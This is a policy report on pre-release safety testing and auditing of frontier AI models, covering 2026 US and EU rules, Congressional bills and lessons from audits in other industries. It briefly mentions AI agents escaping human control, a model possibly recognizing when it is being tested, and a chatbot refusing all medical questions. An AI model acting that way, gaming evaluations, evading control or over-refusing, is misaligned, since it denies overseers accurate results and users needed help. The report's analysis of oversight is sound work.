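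No public order compelled OpenAI to agree to a staggered launch. The nearest thing to a legal basis was an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. According to Fortune (2026), the order directed agencies to create a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. That framework did not yet exist in late June. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models.

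The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, questions how voluntary the arrangement was and sees it as the start of government approval for public releases. The government had just taken the newest models of OpenAI's main rival offline, so OpenAI had reason to agree to a request even if the law did not require it to.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the limited launch, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The government then cleared the model, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July.

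Altman had said publicly that OpenAI planned an open launch on 26 June, but the government's request delayed it by 13 days. The request came before CAISI's clearance, and nobody had published a flaw in the model, so no outside finding caused the delay. Neither side appears to have said whether the tests found a problem or led OpenAI to change anything, so they may have made GPT-5.6 safer or only shown that it was already safe enough.

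### Which laws connect testing to release

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

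A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing them internally. They can skip the outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They send the Commission a full report on each model, normally before launch. They need to publish only a summary, and only if it would help others assess or reduce the risk.

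American states mostly require disclosure. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*), and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Illinois also requires an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, identifies this duty as the main way Illinois goes further than the other two states. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start in January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

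| Rule | Who tests | What becomes public | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer; outside evaluators, with exceptions, if it signed the code; the Commission if it chooses | Summaries of safety documents, where useful for reducing risk | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California and New York laws | The developer | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No official has to approve a release; the state can seek fines |
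| Illinois law | The developer; from 2028 an independent auditor checks compliance | Similar summaries, including how far outside evaluators took part | No official has to approve a release; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive order of 2 June | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No agreed release standards as of early July | Nobody, since taking part is voluntary |
| Export controls, as used in June | No test required | No detailed reasons for the Fable 5 order | The Commerce Department can bar foreign users, which in practice shut out everyone |

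A developer required only to disclose how much outsiders took part in testing its model can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, but the audit checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether a particular model is safe to launch. Similarly, an employer can comply with New York City's hiring law no matter how badly its software scores.

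The AI Act is the only rule in the table that gives a public body power over a model's release through a process designed for AI. Even under the Act, an outside evaluator who finds a serious danger can only report it to the developer or the Commission, and can't require either to act.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the audit requirement, calling the audits "all liability and no standards" in a quote reported by Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The complaint has some merit, because auditors don't yet agree on what a good frontier audit should contain. Illinois has given them a year and a half between the signing and the first audits to reach agreement.

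### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, these steps might later become law.

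Under the deadlines agreed in December, the companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor, but Stan reports that they have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place. An auditor who starts on time may have no standards to audit against for a month. The auditor's report goes to the company's own board, and the accord gives nobody outside the company power to act on it.

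### What the bills in Congress would change

In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

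The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to verify that they follow the law and their own published safety framework. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending would also retain an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework is good enough to control catastrophic risk.

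The difference matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Suppose a framework requires one day of testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge. An auditor would only have to confirm that the company tested for one day, while an IVO could object that a day is too short.

Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

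The Fable 5 order might not have survived these rules. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The risk that a model will help with a weapon, including a cyber weapon, counts only if that help is not publicly available elsewhere. Anthropic's evidence that other public models could do the same thing would have been directly relevant to this condition. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future government might still try to use export controls by describing its concern as national security.

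Three versions of tougher federal law were on the table by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newcomers, and the table adds the accord and a draft bill from Anthropic:

| Proposal | Who evaluates | How a finding could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | It could not, unless the company chose to act |
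| FRONTIER Act | A licensed IVO that the developer retains | The IVO alerts the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The model needs government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | The department must persuade a federal court |

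Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would place government staff inside companies, somewhat as METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic, and have them test models before internal use as well as before public release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities. But apart from emergency powers, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within months of GPT-5.5, so several generations of models could come out before then.

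An earlier bill, from 2025, would have put the Department of Energy in charge of the testing. Biometric Update reports that the bill would have banned the deployment of any covered model whose developer did not take part in the testing, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the California, New York and Illinois rules on frontier safety. Dropping that provision may have lost the act some support. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one.

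### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, the same deadline as in the FRONTIER Act.

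The two bills differ most in what happens next. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model on its own. It would have to make its own case to a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

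The draft's rules on who may evaluate models are also weaker. Evaluators need no license, so they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department gets no authority to set standards for them. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The same incentive exists when an employer picks the auditor of its hiring software, but much more is at stake here.

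Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Requiring a court order is clearly attractive to a company that lost its two newest models on a Friday evening without a detailed explanation, because an independent judge would have asked the government for evidence. But a judge needs time, and a model that really was helping someone build a weapon would presumably stay available during the court proceedings.

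Safety advocates also objected that the draft would override state laws and might stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model. Anthropic then promised to revise the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but a developer who can choose among licensed ones may still pick the most lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could not choose their own. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from the industry to pay for audits.

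The proposal's weak point is that the fees would be opt-in, so a company with something to hide could stay out. Congress could address this by requiring an assigned audit before release, or government agencies could refuse to buy from companies that don't take part. The clearinghouse would choose who examines a model but would not, by itself, decide what happens if the model fails.

The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so an agency that tested models directly would be open to political pressure. The proposal uses accredited private auditors partly because they would be less directly exposed to that pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations raises other questions about any new testing body, including whether developers would have to give it access and whether its findings would need to be secret.

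### The case for and against mandatory vetting

Supporters of mandatory vetting argue that voluntary arrangements are weak. A developer can leave them at any time, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the British institute's usual tests. Sexton points out that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports told Senate leaders that audits must be compulsory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. Its letter cited incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human control.

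In light of the June events, Sexton thinks the government already has a veto over releases and uses it without rules. He asks whether officials would have treated a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, given Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. A statute that specified the tester, the standard and the deadline would protect developers as well as the public.

Opponents doubt that anyone can yet do the vetting well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework, warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes the difficulty of building a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know. A poor compulsory test could be worse than a poor voluntary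 one, because a pass would carry the government's authority.

CAISI is also short of money, with a budget of $15 million. Audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels cost $1 million or more each, so it could afford at most 15 a year even if it spent its whole budget on them. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

Another objection is that government vetting could be too slow. Developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. CAISI cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its limited launch, which shows that vetting can be faster. But that was only one model, and CAISI had the developer's engineers on hand and no agreed standards to apply.

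The most serious objection is that an official who can block a model for being dangerous can also block it because its maker has offended the president, and a law would make that power permanent. Private verifiers reduce this risk but bring back the problem of who pays them. Sexton also notes that neither the July FRONTIER Act nor the discussion draft it was based on required anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. Supporters of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation see its flexibility as a strength because it does not lock in technical standards that may soon be outdated.

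In June the government intervened in releases through export controls and an informal request. The objection about government power would be decisive only if the government would otherwise leave releases alone. The FRONTIER Act provides, in some form, time limits, published reasons and a right to a hearing. These would have given Anthropic more protection than it had, though they would not stop a determined government from using other means.

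### Whether regulation has delayed launches in Europe

Developers often warn that regulation will keep new models from the public. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, tested this claim for Europe in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The paper compares launch dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

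| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the model ranked best at the time | 71 days for one model's web app | None |

The model in the last row was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could build on it from the same day as American ones. Delays have generally become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or Britain late, although some models went only to selected organizations.

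GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both markets. If so, regulation delayed or prevented 56 of 750 possible launches, or about 7.5%. These attributions rely on public sources, and a company that is not ready to launch may blame regulation instead.

The study is weak evidence against compulsory safety testing, because most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but it was unlikely to find much, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

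Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is likely because the EU enforced its law more strictly and was slow to explain how it applied to AI. Unclear rules may therefore delay launches as much as strict ones do. OpenAI and Anthropic also complained in Washington about unclear rules.

Comparing launch dates in other markets with American ones would also miss the effect of a rule that led a developer to delay release everywhere, because there would be no gap between markets. It would miss most of the GPT-5.6 delay, since American customers had to wait too. Fable 5 became unavailable in Europe for 19 days without any European regulator acting, and GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

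## Audits and public disclosure in other product markets

Outside checks on restaurants, hospitals, factories and cars are much older than those on AI, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. The clearest success is in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them, and the dirtiest factories then cut their emissions. The benefits of published scores are less clear. Restaurant grades in Los Angeles raised hygiene scores but had no proven effect on illness, and report cards on American heart surgery seem to have harmed the sickest patients.

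### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, and a month after the broadcast the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result in the window, where customers could see it. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the number.

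*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

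Scores could have risen because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient, knowing that a point or two might now lose a restaurant its A. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which inspectors could not influence. They reported that the grade cards reduced these admissions by 20%, and this became their best-known result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

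Ho and colleagues had accepted the figure and planned to use hospital admissions to judge a grading system they had designed for the Seattle area. But admissions varied too much from year to year, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had been so clear there. The original study had five years of hospital data. Ho and colleagues collected 26 years, along with laboratory-confirmed cases, which are far more numerous.

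One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, and investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling across the region before Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grade cards in 1998. That year, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found an "effect" of about the same size.

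They also found a fault in the original statistical model, which allowed the comparison area only one trend for both food poisoning and other digestive disorders. Suppose that admissions for food poisoning fall by 30% in both Los Angeles and the surrounding counties, while admissions for other digestive disorders rise by 4% in both. The cards would have had no effect, because the changes were the same in both places. But the model could not subtract the 34-point gap in the surrounding counties, so it would attribute the whole gap in Los Angeles to the cards. With Southern California as the comparison, correcting this fault changed the estimate from a fall of about a quarter to almost nothing.

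In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have led restaurants in neighbouring counties to improve. Such improvements could explain some of the decline after 1998, but not the decline in the two years before.

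Nobody in this exchange disputed the results on scores and revenue. The grades clearly affected where people ate, but nobody has shown that they reduced illness. The scores may also be unreliable. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project summarizes his findings as grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

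### Heart surgery report cards

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital that took hard cases would not look worse than one that avoided them. But a surgeon who examines a patient can find risks that the formula leaves out, and can turn the patient away if those risks make death likely.

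*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened, using records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. Earlier researchers had looked only at patients who had the operation and had found that fewer of them died. The 2003 study also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

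Bypass patients in the two states became healthier on arrival, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The bypass patients' hospital use in the previous year fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but only on less ill patients did the number increase. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and more had another heart attack. Hospital spending rose for both the sicker and the less ill patients. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among bypass patients, so researchers who looked only at that group might have called the report cards a success.

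A hypothetical example shows how a surgeon's published death rate can improve while patients do worse. There are 115 people who need treatment, and the surgeon has time for 100 operations. Lower-risk patients have a 1% chance of dying, with or without surgery. Higher-risk patients have a 10% chance of dying with surgery and a 20% chance without it.

| | Before the report card | After the report card |
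|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk patients operated on | 80 of 95 | 95 of 95 |
| Higher-risk patients operated on | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 1.45 |
| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Expected deaths among all 115 patients | 2.95 | 4.45 |

The surgeon is no more skilled than before, yet the published death rate has almost halved and total deaths have risen by half. Risk adjustment would correct the rate only if the formula could identify the 20 higher-risk patients.

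In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards. The cards also helped by leading teaching hospitals to treat a larger share of the sicker patients, who may gain the most from a skilled team.

The study covers at most four years of report cards, too short a time for weak surgeons to retire or for hospitals to rebuild their departments. It also assumes that nothing else changed heart care in the two states at the same time. When Dranove and colleagues used only three nearby states for comparison, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the rise in heart failure among sicker patients remained.

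### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. An auditor caught cheating could lose its licence. Even so, a factory could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, and factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

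Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
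- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

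Rechecking 20% of reports is enough to worry an auditor with many clients. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, and an auditor falsifies ten, there is an 89% chance that the engineers will recheck at least one of them.

Near the end of the experiment the engineers also checked factories under the old system, which gave the researchers true and reported figures for both groups:

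| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' invented readings were usually just below the limit, presumably because such readings attract less attention than very low ones.

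Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The difference therefore came mainly from how auditors worked under each system rather than from better auditors joining the experiment.

Six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the factories that cleaned up were mainly those far above it.

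The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found a factory polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest audit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better audits might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

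The experiment's main weakness is that it tested the four changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the experiment had too few factories to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who wanted clients to rehire it would still gain from being lenient. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also enlarge the estimated fall in pollution, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

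Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks each factory's auditor without input from the factory or the regulator, and the factory pays a fixed price.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Every car model sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission standards. Volkswagen obtained certificates for its diesel cars by cheating. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were being tested in a laboratory and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

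Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014, in work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, while the third, a BMW, mostly met it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the fault appeared in both older and newer models, which used different equipment to clean the exhaust.

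The road test covered only three cars and could not show why emissions were high. Volkswagen used that uncertainty for more than a year, blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board (CARB), tested the updated cars and found little improvement.

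CARB and the EPA then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015, the company admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device". CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university's work with raising the questions that led the agencies to the defeat device software. The outside test was therefore necessary, or at least much faster than waiting for regulators to notice a practice that began with 2009 models. But Volkswagen had known the researchers' results for over a year and admitted using the device only when it stood to lose a year's diesel sales.

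The official test had failed to detect Volkswagen's defeat devices because it was always the same and Volkswagen knew it in advance. A week after making the case public, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such devices to its checks.

### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

From 2009, Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays, padded cradles that held a baby at an angle. On 5 April 2019, the company and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) warned parents to stop using the cradle once a baby was three months old or could roll over. They cited ten deaths since 2015 of babies who had rolled over while unstrapped.

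Three days later Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, published an investigation that linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths since 2011, including those of younger babies. The American Academy of Pediatrics called for a recall the next day, and Fisher-Price recalled every sleeper on 12 April.

Consumer Reports had the numbers only because CPSC staff had accidentally sent it accident data without removing the product names. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the agency may publish about a product the public could identify. The agency must normally give the manufacturer 15 days' notice and a chance to comment, and must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. A company that objects can go to court. The agency can move faster when it finds that public safety requires it, but in practice it usually negotiates the wording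 of a warning with the company, as it did with the Rock 'n Play.

The rule protects companies from false alarms, which a bare count of deaths can cause. Thousands of American babies die suddenly in their sleep every year, so some would die in any sleeper that millions of families own. Consumer Reports did not compare the death rate in the Rock 'n Play with the rate in flat cribs. But its case also rested on medical advice that babies should sleep on a flat, firm surface, and the CPSC later commissioned a study that found none of the inclined sleepers it tested safe for sleep.

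The recall came four days after the article, which is good evidence that publication mattered, because Fisher-Price already knew of many of the deaths and had just agreed to a much milder warning. But the recall did not remove every sleeper from people's homes. When Fisher-Price and the CPSC repeated the recall in January 2023, they knew of about 100 deaths, at least eight of which had occurred after the first recall.

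### Deadlines for fixing software

People who find security flaws in software have argued for decades about when to publish them. Publishing a flaw warns users and embarrasses the vendor, but also alerts attackers to it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which the Gender Shades auditors adapted for face recognition.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether vendors fix software flaws faster when the flaws are made public. They used records from the early 2000s kept by the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to vendors, and by the security site SecurityFocus. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public. If, for example, the daily chance of a fix rose from 1% to 2.5%, half of flaws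 would be fixed within 27 days instead of 69. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than companies with private code.

The study was observational, so the flaws that became public may have differed from those that stayed secret. For instance, people might publish simple flaws earlier, and simple flaws are also quick to fix. The result also doesn't show how much harm was done in the meantime. In a separate study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora and two colleagues found that releasing a fix for a previously secret flaw set off a burst of attacks, presumably because attackers studied the fix and targeted people who had not installed it.

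The deadlines now in use are meant to allow for both problems. CERT normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the vendor has a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. In 2025 the team also began naming the vendor and product within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving details of the flaw.

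Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so vendors know when their customers will find out about a flaw they haven't fixed. It reported 376 flaws under this deadline between 2019 and 2021, and by its own count vendors fixed 93% of them. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have become better at fixing flaws for other reasons.

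### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system closely resembles how employers in New York City hire bias auditors and how Illinois developers will hire theirs. The experiment suggests that certification alone will not keep auditors honest, since Gujarat already certified its auditors. It supports the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, and it suggests adding random rechecks. Rechecking a model should be easier than rechecking a chimney, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the version the first auditor tested.

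Frontier AI has far fewer auditors and audits than Gujarat's audit market did. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members. Because those members specialize in different risks, a regulator assigning auditors at random might have only one or two candidates for some tests. At Gujarat's recheck rate, an evaluator who writes three reports a year would have only a 49% chance of having any of them rechecked, so a regulator would probably need to recheck most frontier audits.

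AI companies can improve their scores in the same ways as surgeons. IBM's reported error rate for darker-skinned women was low partly because the company left out the answers its software was unsure about. An auditor can guard against this as Dranove and colleagues did, by counting everyone the product might affect, including people whose cases it declined to handle. For example, a chatbot that refuses every medical question never gives dangerous medical advice, but its users may go without help they need.

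Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize a test. A language model may learn to recognize one without anyone intending it, as Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 suggest, so a developer could report a misleading score in good faith. The remedy in both cases is to test the product in conditions it cannot distinguish from ordinary use. This is easier with a car, which a researcher can rent and drive. Outsiders can also test a chatbot this way if it is on sale, but not a model that a company uses only internally.

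Frequent updates make AI audits outdated sooner. A car keeps the same engine for years, whereas Mythos Preview completed an attack in May that it had failed in April. A developer could therefore replace a flawed version of a model before a 90-day deadline expires, and might never say whether the next version has the same flaw. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers can repair or withdraw it for every user at once, as FoloToy did with its bear. Fisher-Price did not have that option, and AI developers lose it once people have downloaded a model's weights.

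A software patch usually fixes a specific flaw, and whoever reported the flaw can check that it is gone. Repairs to an AI model are harder to define, because a developer may block one wording of a harmful request while others still work. A disclosure deadline for AI would therefore need to specify a retest as well as a date. Publishing a jailbreak can also expose other developers' models, because the same jailbreak often works on several, so an auditor may have to warn every affected developer before publishing and wait for the slowest to fix the problem.

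Measures of AI are less settled than measures of pollution. The engineers in Gujarat could call a report false because both sides used the same instruments and the law limited dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, they may have used different tools or computing budgets, and no law limits how much help a model may give. Even hospitals got different results from the same sepsis scores when they changed the definition of sepsis. Until evaluators agree on methods, a recheck can show that two results differ but not that anyone was dishonest.

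AI developers also face weaker pressure from customers than restaurants do. A diner in Los Angeles could choose among about 20,000 restaurants, and an A grade raised a restaurant's revenue far more than a B did. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a business that has built its products on one of them cannot switch quickly. Arora and colleagues found that software vendors fixed a flaw faster when rivals had the same flaw, so having few rivals may also slow repairs.

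Restrictions on publication go further in AI than in consumer products. Section 6(b) delays publication by the CPSC and gives the manufacturer a chance to object, but the agency can eventually publish. Outsiders who test an OpenAI model before release need the company's approval to publish. A rule like Section 6(b) would improve their position, because the company would get notice and time to object instead of a veto.

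Having so few developers also makes it hard to learn which rules work. Duflo and colleagues could divide 473 factories at random, but half a dozen AI companies are too few for that. Researchers could randomize the findings instead. They might report a hundred minor flaws, give developers 30 days to fix a random half and 90 days to fix the rest, and retest all the flaws after four months. That would show whether a shorter deadline produces faster repairs, and whether those repairs hold up as well as the slower ones.
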